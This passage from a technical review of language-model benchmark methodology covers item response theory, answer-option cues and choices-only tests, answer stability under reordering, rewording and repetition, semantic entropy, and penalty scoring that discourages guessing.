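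*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found something similar with about 100 models. One of its tests was a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, where the model has to produce the numerical answer itself. Guessing should almost never work on these problems, yet the estimated floors ranked them somewhat similarly across languages, with an agreement of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared pattern probably reflects which problems weak models can solve.

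The floor can also make a fitted model less useful. Dhar and colleagues used each version to select the most informative half of the questions in a multilingual edition of MMLU, then checked whether that half ranked new models in the same order as the whole test. With the three-parameter version, the correlation was 0.78 when they selected by difficulty and discrimination, and 0.69 when they also used the floor. A random half gave about 0.7. The one-parameter version gave a median correlation of 1.00, even though the three-parameter version usually fitted the original answers better.

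For finding errors in the answer key, a ceiling on the probability that a model matches the key has proved more useful than a floor. If a question is sound, more able models should agree with the key more often. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions where more able models agree less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. They fitted each question twice, once assuming that very able models always match the key and once assuming that they never do, and ranked questions by how much better the second fit was. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 top-ranked questions had wrong keys, based on the verdicts of several strong models.

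When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer loses the point, while one that matches the key gains a point it shouldn't have. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (one trained to score other models' replies), agreed with 78% of the faulty keys on tests of preference judgements, while similar models agreed with 38%. Blind guessing doesn't explain this gap. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen the test material in training or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but answer patterns alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

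### Dependence on the other models

Item response theory measures an examinee relative to the others tested with it. By convention, an ability of zero is the group's average, and a reported ability of 1.2 doesn't show which group was used, as Choi (2026) points out in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*. The estimated floors also depend on the group, because testing only strong models gives almost no evidence about how often a weak one would succeed. A change in the estimated floor changes the estimated chance that a right answer was a guess.

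Language models are also a small and unusual group of examinees. A school exam may have many thousands of test takers, while a benchmark may have results from only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that repeating a question to the same model can reduce random noise but doesn't add an independent examinee. Related models can also share errors, so 100 models can provide less information than 100 independent examinees. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by excluding models whose answers were too similar.

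Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, one with answer probabilities and the other with right-or-wrong marks, and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two testing protocols. Where answer probabilities aren't available, as with some reasoning models, evaluators can still record the model's final choice of letter, which is all that Bock's original version requires.

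## How much can a model score without the knowledge a question tests?

A model that doesn't know an answer can still do better than chance by using clues in the options. The correction for guessing doesn't account for this, because it assumes that such a model picks blindly. Evaluators use a choices-only test to measure how much the options help. They show the model the options without the question and ask it to pick the right one. If the options contain no clues, accuracy should be close to chance.

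### Cues in the options

People who write test questions often accidentally leave cues in the options. The right answer may be the longest and most detailed, it may be the odd one out, such as the only even number among four, or it may share words with the wrong ones. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives the example of a question with the options "an abundance of fire", "zero snow", "a plethora of snow" and "frogs falling from the sky". The right answer is "a plethora of snow", which shares the word "snow" with one of the wrong options.

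Some cues work only alongside the question, such as an option that doesn't fit the question's grammar. A choices-only test misses those.

A model can also find the right option by inferring the question from the options. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only option related to drinks. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can because it is recyclable. Unlike the first route, the second requires some of the knowledge that the question tests.

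### The first experiments with language models

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, showing them only the answer choices. HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the benchmark's most common answer. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were right.

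The researchers then tested three explanations. One was that the models had memorised the letter of each answer from the benchmark. To check this, the researchers showed the question but put the text of the right answer in all four positions, left the options blank or removed them. The models almost never beat the baseline, so they probably hadn't memorised the letters. However, a model that had learned the answers' wording from a copy with the options in another order would also fail to beat the baseline.

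Another possibility was that some options look right on their own. The researchers showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the right option and one distractor got half a point, the expected score from guessing between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably also comparing options.

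Finally, the researchers asked the models to write the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as picking an option directly. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had picked the right option on ARC and written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, the model's question had the same meaning as the real one.

### Reasoning models

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which might make them better at exploiting cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Without seeing the question, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

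Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the models could see the question. Longer reasoning improved GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy only slightly. The models also kept guessing when they could choose "I don't know". Adding that option on ARC lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy with reasoning only from 52.9% to 48.5%.

The researchers classified 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC questions to see how the models chose answers. Sometimes a model relied on a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns or tried to infer the question. For instance, given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

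When a model tried to infer the question and then picked the right option, the question it inferred matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it picked a wrong option. This suggests that much of the success comes from reconstructing the question. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers ran several checks and found no sign that the reasoning was misleading, but they treat it only as soft evidence.

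The SuperGPQA results are more worrying. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly higher with the question than with the answer options alone, so their scores could have come mostly from the options. With reasoning, the gap grew noticeably, which is evidence that the models were then using the question.

### Counting only the shallow cues

The *BenchMarker* toolkit tries to distinguish answers found through shallow cues from answers found by inferring the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each pick an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. The toolkit counts a benchmark question as having a shortcut if a majority of the three models pick the right answer but don't guess the right question.

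This rule makes the problem look much smaller. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the share of suspect questions falls from 83% to 6%. The toolkit finds shortcuts in 12% of MMLU questions, 31% of HellaSwag questions, and just over a fifth of the questions in SocialIQA, a test of social common sense.

These rates are approximate. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the questions used to check it, which is too low for a rate such as 6% to be precise. The rule can also err in both directions. A model might pick an option because of a shallow cue and only then invent a question to fit it, or it might use real knowledge to rule out three false statements without ever working out the question.

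If shallow cues inflated ordinary scores, models should do better on questions that contain them. Balepur and colleagues tested this with ten models that could see the questions. Averaged across the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on questions with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. On SuperGPQA, however, accuracy was higher on questions with shortcuts, at 53% compared with 47%. Questions with shortcuts may be harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from cues.

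### Repairing a benchmark

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired one right answer with four or five wrong ones, and some of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other. A model could therefore improve its chances by avoiding options that said the same thing. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

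In response, the benchmark's creators made a new version with one right and one wrong answer per question, matched as closely as they could in format and length. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, found that models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated and that nearly all models scored higher on the new one. They took the higher scores as a sign that the extra options had not been helping models. But random guessing would score 50% on average with two options and at most 20% with five or more. If a model scores 60% with five options and 70% with two, its scores after correction for guessing are 50% and 40%. The higher raw scores therefore don't show that models had ignored the cues, though the correlation suggests that the old ranking was sound.

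The new version has its own cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and negation. The classifier picked out true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing a question. Negation was the most useful feature, since 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to chance, and largely preserved the ranking of 14 models.

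A more powerful classifier can find more clues to the right answer in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick right answers from the options alone. They tested it on questions left out of its training.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
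| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected partly to reduce this problem. Models simply prompted with the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scores higher. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and a language model wrote many of the extra distractors. After correction for guessing, the classifier scores about 34% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on MMLU. Adding options makes blind guesses less likely to succeed, but it can make informed guesses easier if the new distractors are recognisable.

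Another problem with MMLU-Pro is that some questions have more than one right answer. Balepur and colleagues' toolkit flagged 22% of its questions for this, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the keyed answer is "zero", but "does not change" is among the distractors, so a model that knows the answer might choose that option and lose the point.

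### Do cues change the ranking?

A benchmark might still rank models correctly even if cues raise their scores. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set of paired questions that have the same options but different answers. For example, both questions in a pair might have the options "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for the first and "the rain" for the second. A model that ignores the question can score no higher than 50%, whatever cues the options contain.

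They built 820 such questions from six existing benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense. A model that owed its position to cues more than its rivals did should rank lower on the contrast set. None of the 12 models dropped markedly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 between the original and new rankings when the prompt included five worked examples and 0.91 when it included ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about four pairs changed order with five examples and about three with ten.

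More recent evidence supports this. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with shortcuts from their 12 benchmarks, the ranking of their ten models didn't change.

These results support the rankings but don't show that the scores are accurate. If cues added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would be the same and every score would be ten points too high. The contrast set can't measure such an increase either, because its questions have only two options and are therefore easier to get right by chance than most of the original questions.

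### Taking the options away

Answer matching hides the options, so a model can't use cues in them. The model writes a short answer instead, and a second language model compares it with the key. Chandak and colleagues tested how well this works on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program's marking on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the checker. Multiple-choice marking of the same problems scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors were points given for problems the model got wrong when it had to write the answer itself.

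Scores on GPQA Diamond also fell by more than 20%, to about 60% for the best models tested, when models had to answer without seeing options. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while some open models fell significantly. These changes are compatible with the contrast-set study, which gave models the options, because models that use cues to a similar extent can still differ in how well they produce an answer.

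Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. "Which of these is a mammal?", for example, has thousands of right answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore kept only questions that human annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share of science and mathematics questions among those that remained.

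In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran a larger comparison in medicine, giving 12 models 2,576 four-option questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least 24 points, and the two medical models lost the most, 38 and 40 points.

Blind guessing can explain only part of this drop. If the models knew only the 50.9% of answers they could produce themselves and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, they would score $0.509 + 0.491/4$, or about 63%. The actual score was 19 points higher. Shallow cues could account for some of that gap, but so could partial knowledge that lets a model rule out distractors. The models may also have recognised answers they couldn't produce, which is arguably knowledge rather than guessing. This study also didn't filter out questions that depend on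 their options, so some free-response answers may have been reasonable but different from the key.

Showing the options also narrowed the score gap between larger and smaller models. Each developer's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then hid the question and asked each model to reconstruct it from the options. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. The questions are often detailed descriptions of a patient, so the researchers treat a successful reconstruction as a possible sign that the model saw the question in training. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, and this gap grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. But models answered between 56% and 71% of all questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them,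 so familiarity probably doesn't explain most of the score. The test can't separate memory from inference, since a model with more medical knowledge should be better at both reconstructing questions and answering them.

### The least wrong option

An evaluator can also keep the options but stop the model from relying on a comparison between them. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above". If this removed the right answer, "None of the above" became correct, and the model had to reject all the other options.

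Across six benchmarks, 18 open models lost about 12 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%. It had been close to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on the original tests but ended up 12 points behind. On harder tests where the models could reason step by step, GPT-4o lost 3.9 points, Gemini Flash 2.0 lost 7.8 and GPT-4o Mini lost 8.2.

The method doesn't work when the question asks for the best answer and several options are partly right. If the evaluator removes the best one, the second best becomes the right choice, and it is a mistake to score "None of the above" as correct. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions, which made up about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged. The lost points can also overstate guessing, because an examinee may know the answer is missing and still hesitate to choose "None of the above", as studies of students have found.

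Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that such drops may occur because a model picks the option that seems least wrong, without judging it to be right or the others to be false. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the right answer with "None of the above". It also fell when they turned the wrong options into true-or-false questions, which a model can't answer by comparing options.

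This fits the graded view of knowledge, in which a model's most probable option may still be more likely wrong than right. Choosing that option can be a good informed guess, but it doesn't meet the standard for reliable knowledge.

### Choices-only accuracy as a new chance level

Using choices-only accuracy in place of chance when correcting a score can lower the result considerably. If a model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, its corrected score is about 78% with the usual chance level of 10%, but would be 66% with the trained classifier's 41%.

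But the correction needs the model's accuracy on questions it can't answer from knowledge, which the choices-only test doesn't measure. The 41% came from a small model trained as a classifier on the benchmark's own options, and the same model scored only 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without that training. A choices-only score also includes questions that the model has enough knowledge to reconstruct, and it leaves out any help that the real question gives in ruling out distractors. Balepur and Rudinger point out that a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it is given. Barring misinformation, 78% is still an upper limit on the share of questions the model can answer from knowledge, but the true share may be well below that because of cues.

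An above-chance result therefore shows that the model can use information in the options to predict the answers. It doesn't show that the model did so on the real test, or that it lacks the knowledge being tested. A near-chance result doesn't rule out cues in the options, because another model or a trained classifier might find them.

A model's score without the question is more useful when compared with its score on the full test. If a model scores 85% with the question and 45% without it, the question clearly made a difference. If the two scores are nearly equal, as they were for some models on SuperGPQA, the benchmark provides little evidence that the model can answer its questions. This problem also matters for tests of hazardous knowledge.

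## Do correct answers survive reordering, rewording and repetition?

A model that got a question right by luck will probably get it wrong when an evaluator asks again. Evaluators can reorder the options, reword the question, or repeat it, and count an answer as known only if the model is right every time.

### Rotating the options

Rotating a four-option question through four orders puts each option in each position once. A model that guesses at random, independently each time, has a 1 in $4^4 = 256$ chance of picking the right option in all four orders. If it can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the others, the chance is 1 in 16. A model that always answers "A" never gets all four right, because the right option is in position A in only one order.

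If each answer is an independent draw, model A passes the rotation test on the 60 or so questions it knows. Model B has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, so it passes on about 24, since $0.7^4 = 0.24$.

Such a large difference is possible only at moderate accuracy. Every question that fails the test adds at least one wrong answer to the total, so a model with an average accuracy of 95% over four rotations fails on at most 20% of questions. At 70% accuracy, it could pass anywhere from 0 to 70% of questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) uses the same reasoning to bound the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations.

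They measured flip rates for 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, always taking the most probable letter as the answer. One question asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only in the original order, where A was "heat". In the other three, it still gave "heat" 32–44% of the probability. An ordinary benchmark, which uses only the original order, would have given the model a full point for partial knowledge and a habit of choosing A.

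In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka blamed performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% under reordering on this same combination of uncertainty among the top options and a bias towards certain positions. Ok and colleagues' results support the role of uncertainty. Typically, in about 85% of their comparisons between a question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between its two most probable options.

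### Preferences for a letter

Favoring one letter doesn't raise a score much if the right answers are spread evenly. On MMLU, the right answer is A for 23% of questions and D for 27%, averaged across subjects, so a model that always answered D would score about four points higher than one that always answered A.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured models' preferences for particular answer letters by removing the question and replacing every option with the word "choice". All the models they tested favoured A. They then made four versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that is never correct, and took a model's lowest score across the four as its result. Scores were lowest on the version in which A is never correct.

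| Model | Ordinary MMLU | A is never right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% |

If a model answers A whenever it doesn't know, its score in the last column is the share of answers it knows, with no correction for guessing. GPT-2 seems to do this, since it was nearly always right when the answer was A and nearly always wrong otherwise. The models were all small, and Moore and colleagues gave them no worked examples, so the effect may not be the same size in larger models.

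Position can also affect whether a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options on a test of social bias, where one option is that the answer is unknown. On 7.8% of questions, the model switched between that option and a definite answer, although its overall abstention rate hardly changed.

Ok and colleagues compared two ways to correct for a model's preference for certain answer letters. Without correction, when every right option was moved to the same letter, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letters. Dividing each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's preference for it cut this gap to 9.6 points, but answers changed between rotations of the options as often as before. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse cut the gap to 8.2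 points and made answers change much less often. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. A correction can therefore make a model look more consistent mainly by making it repeat the same wrong answers.

### Repeating the question

Repeating a question tests the randomness in a model's answers without changing the prompt. With five independent samples per question, A is right all five times on about 60 questions. B has a 70% chance of being right on each sample, so it is right all five times on only about 17 ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). Lucky guesses add almost nothing to A's count, because a blind guess among four options is right five times in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

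Five samples are too few to establish high reliability, though. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly gets all five right 59% of the time. To get that below 5%, an evaluator needs 29 samples. But requiring all 29 to be correct would fail a model with a 99% chance about a quarter of the time, so a strict test with many samples also rejects some answers most people would call reliable.

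Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had eight reasoning models answer each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test five times. The six larger models, most of them from 2025, gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of questions. The two small models did so on 35% and 45%.

Ku concludes that voting among samples can't correct the larger models' errors because those errors are deterministic. GPT-5's results suggest otherwise, since most of its first-answer errors were unstable. Its first answers were 97.3% accurate, or about 28 errors, and taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of them.

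Ku also shuffled the options. The accuracy of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, from 56.7% to 57.5%, but the model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158. GPT-5 lost three and gained two. Average accuracy can therefore hide many unstable answers. The new order may not have caused these changes, though, because the models might also have changed their answers to an identical prompt.

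Ok and colleagues tested three closed models on 535 MMLU questions and compared how often two answers differed when the order stayed the same and when it changed.

| Model | Same order | Different order | Any change over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model whose answers changed clearly more often with reordering than with repetition. Without the repeated prompt, an evaluator might have attributed all the changes in the last column to option order. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) also found a small order effect for Luna, which was 1.1–1.5 points more accurate on geographic tasks when the options were in a dataset's original order than when they were shuffled.

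Position bias is hard to detect in very accurate models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tested every option order on four commercial models and could detect the bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that scores 98% may still prefer one letter, but it has few uncertain answers that the preference could change.

Some apparent changes in a model's answers come from the scoring program, which may miss an answer that the model words differently on the second attempt. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) raised the average accuracy of eight small models from 57.6% to 60.3% by changing only how they extracted answers from the same replies.

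### Guesses that pass every test

A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and each of the three distractors 20% always outputs the right option at temperature 0, so it passes any number of repetitions. It can also pass all 24 orders of the options, because a position preference would have to double a distractor's probability to match the right option's, and many models have weaker preferences than that.

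Whether an informed guess like this passes the rotation test therefore depends on how far ahead the leading option is and how strong the position bias is. If a developer removes the bias, the model will pass more often without having learned anything.

Sampling at temperature 1 exposes this guess, because the model would be right five times in a row only 1% of the time. At temperature 0, evaluators learn almost nothing about the model's knowledge by repeating a question, but they learn something by rotating the answer options or rewording the question, because the prompt changes.

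Reordering also leaves cues in the options intact, since the longest option stays the longest in any position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options from a legal multiple-choice test without the questions, and put the correct option in each of the four positions. Average accuracy stayed within about two points of that for the original order, so the models were responding to something in the options' content.

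### Rewording the question

Rewording also works on short-answer questions, which have no options to reorder, but a reworded question may not mean quite the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write paraphrases and two automatic checks to discard those whose meaning had changed. People who reviewed about 1,250 question pairs judged that 92–98% of them had the same meaning, depending on the dataset.

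The researchers tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with randomness turned off. When the questions were reworded, average accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 38.3% to 37.4% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and from 94.0% to 89.7% on school mathematics. Individual answers were less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the mark on the original wording differed from the most common mark across all the wordings.

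That 23% overstates how often models moved between right and wrong, because abstentions were marked separately from wrong answers. GPT-3.5's mark changed on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but it was right on 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by the most common mark. At most 15.9% of questions, the sum of the two, can have changed to or from right, so the remaining changes must be between a wrong answer and an abstention.

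Rewording seems to affect models' scores more than their rankings, as reordering often does. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased nearly 54,000 benchmark questions. According to Faghih and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy dropped significantly, but the models' rankings stayed largely the same.

### Grading knowledge by frequency

An evaluator can also grade how well a model knows an answer by how often it gets the question right. The evaluator might call the answer highly known if the model gives it on every attempt, partly known if only on some, and unknown if never. Faghih and colleagues treat the share of questions a model gets right on every wording as its reliable knowledge, and the share it gets right on at least one wording as an approximate upper limit on its latent knowledge.

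On multiple-choice questions, the upper figure mostly reflects luck. With five independent attempts, a blind guesser is right at least once on 76% of four-option questions. Model A would then have about 60 highly known answers, 30 partly known and 10 unknown, although it knows nothing about the 40 in the last two groups. B would have 17 highly known answers and almost all the rest partly known. The "partly known" grade would therefore cover both A's lucky guesses and B's partial knowledge.

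Blind luck matters much less on short-answer questions, but informed guessing still matters. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models each question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and temperature settings. If a model's original answer was wrong but any variation produced the right one, they counted the knowledge as accessible. If the model was wrong every time and never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation and inferred that the knowledge was probably missing or out of reach. About ten wordings gave much the same labels as all 30.

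However, among the errors that some variation corrected, a Gemma model answered the typical question correctly on only 17% of wordings, and a Llama model on 13%. A model guessing among six plausible names would do about as well. These right answers show that the model has some relevant information, but they fall far short of reliable knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the variations tried, since another wording could still produce a right answer to a question labelled as a confabulation.

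### Errors that repeat

A model can repeat misinformation as consistently as knowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more drawn at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In tests of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

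Comparing different models can help because they often make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Agreement between two unrelated models is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two samples from one model, though both models may have learned the same error from similar training data.

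### Disagreement in meaning

Short answers can differ in wording and still agree, as "Paris" and "the French capital" do. Semantic entropy measures disagreement after grouping the sampled replies by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the replies falls into group $k$, the entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten replies that form groups of five, three and two by meaning have an entropy of 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

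This blind spot is large in practice. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew ten or more replies per question from four models on seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*. Among questions answered wrongly, the share whose replies all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

Researchers usually score how well such a measure detects errors by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets. Tan and colleagues found scores of 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. Scores near or below 0.5 are almost inevitable for self-consistent errors because their entropy is close to zero, and right answers can hardly have lower entropy.

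The grouping step may cause some of the failures, because two summaries that differ in only one figure can be similar enough to be grouped together. When Pawar and colleagues used degrees of similarity instead of separate groups, the score for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75. The same method scored only 0.47 for the older GPT-4.1-mini, so the improvement isn't dependable.

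A model's token probabilities can show uncertainty even when all its replies agree. When all replies fell into one group, uncertainty based on these probabilities was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21–56% of the wrong answers still had lower uncertainty than the typical right answer.

### Right answers under pressure

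A model can also give the same right answer every time and then change it after reading something misleading. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

They then looked for a better predictor of which answers would last. For each fact, they asked the model roughly eight related questions, such as other facts about the same person. They scored each answer by multiplying the model's success rate on the original question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. Among answers that were perfectly repeatable, they compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. When the model saw other agents' misleading replies, accuracy fell by 18 points in the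 high group and 29 in the low group. For a reasoning version of the same model, it fell by 11 and 23 points.

Testing related knowledge therefore provides information that repeating the question does not. A changed answer under pressure from other agents is still ambiguous, because the model may have had the right information and deferred to them. That would be a serious weakness in use, but it wouldn't mean the original answer was a guess.

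## What do scores show when wrong answers cost points?

Consistency tests evaluate the answers a model gives, regardless of its confidence in them. An evaluator can also let the model abstain and subtract points for wrong answers. A model that can distinguish its guesses from its knowledge then does best by skipping the guesses least likely to be right, so its score includes fewer lucky guesses.

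### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - L(1-p)$$

points from answering. This beats abstaining only if $p$ exceeds the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% when it loses 3 and 90% when it loses 9. Without a penalty the threshold is zero, because guessing never lowers the score.

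Holzinger's correction for guessing sets the penalty at $1/(C-1)$, which puts the threshold at $1/C$, the chance level. A guess that is even slightly better than blind therefore still raises the expected score. Discouraging informed guesses requires a larger penalty.

Model A has 60 known answers out of 100, and model B has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. Their expected scores depend on the penalty for wrong answers and on when each model abstains.

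| Penalty | Threshold | A or B, answering everything | A's best score | B's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 | 0 |

At a penalty of 3, A can still score 60 by answering only what it knows. B does best by abstaining on every question, because its 70% chance of being right is below the threshold. Plain accuracy and the corrected score don't distinguish the two models, but scoring them at several penalties does. As the penalty rises, A's best score levels off at 60, while B's falls to zero at about 2.3.

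This works only if A can identify the 60 questions it knows. If it estimates a 70% chance of being right on every question, then with a penalty of 3 it will abstain on all of them and score 0, as B does. A low score can therefore come from a model's lack of knowledge or from its poor judgment of which answers it knows. A model that knows 70 answers but is confidently wrong about the other 30 will also score low. It will answer every question and get −20, although it knows more than A.

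### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the zero threshold helps explain why language models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating falsehoods. In their proof, a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none.

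Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so Kalai and colleagues expect accuracy-based scores to favour models that guess. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), describes models as always being in "test-taking" mode. The proof shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much it has shaped real models. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules.

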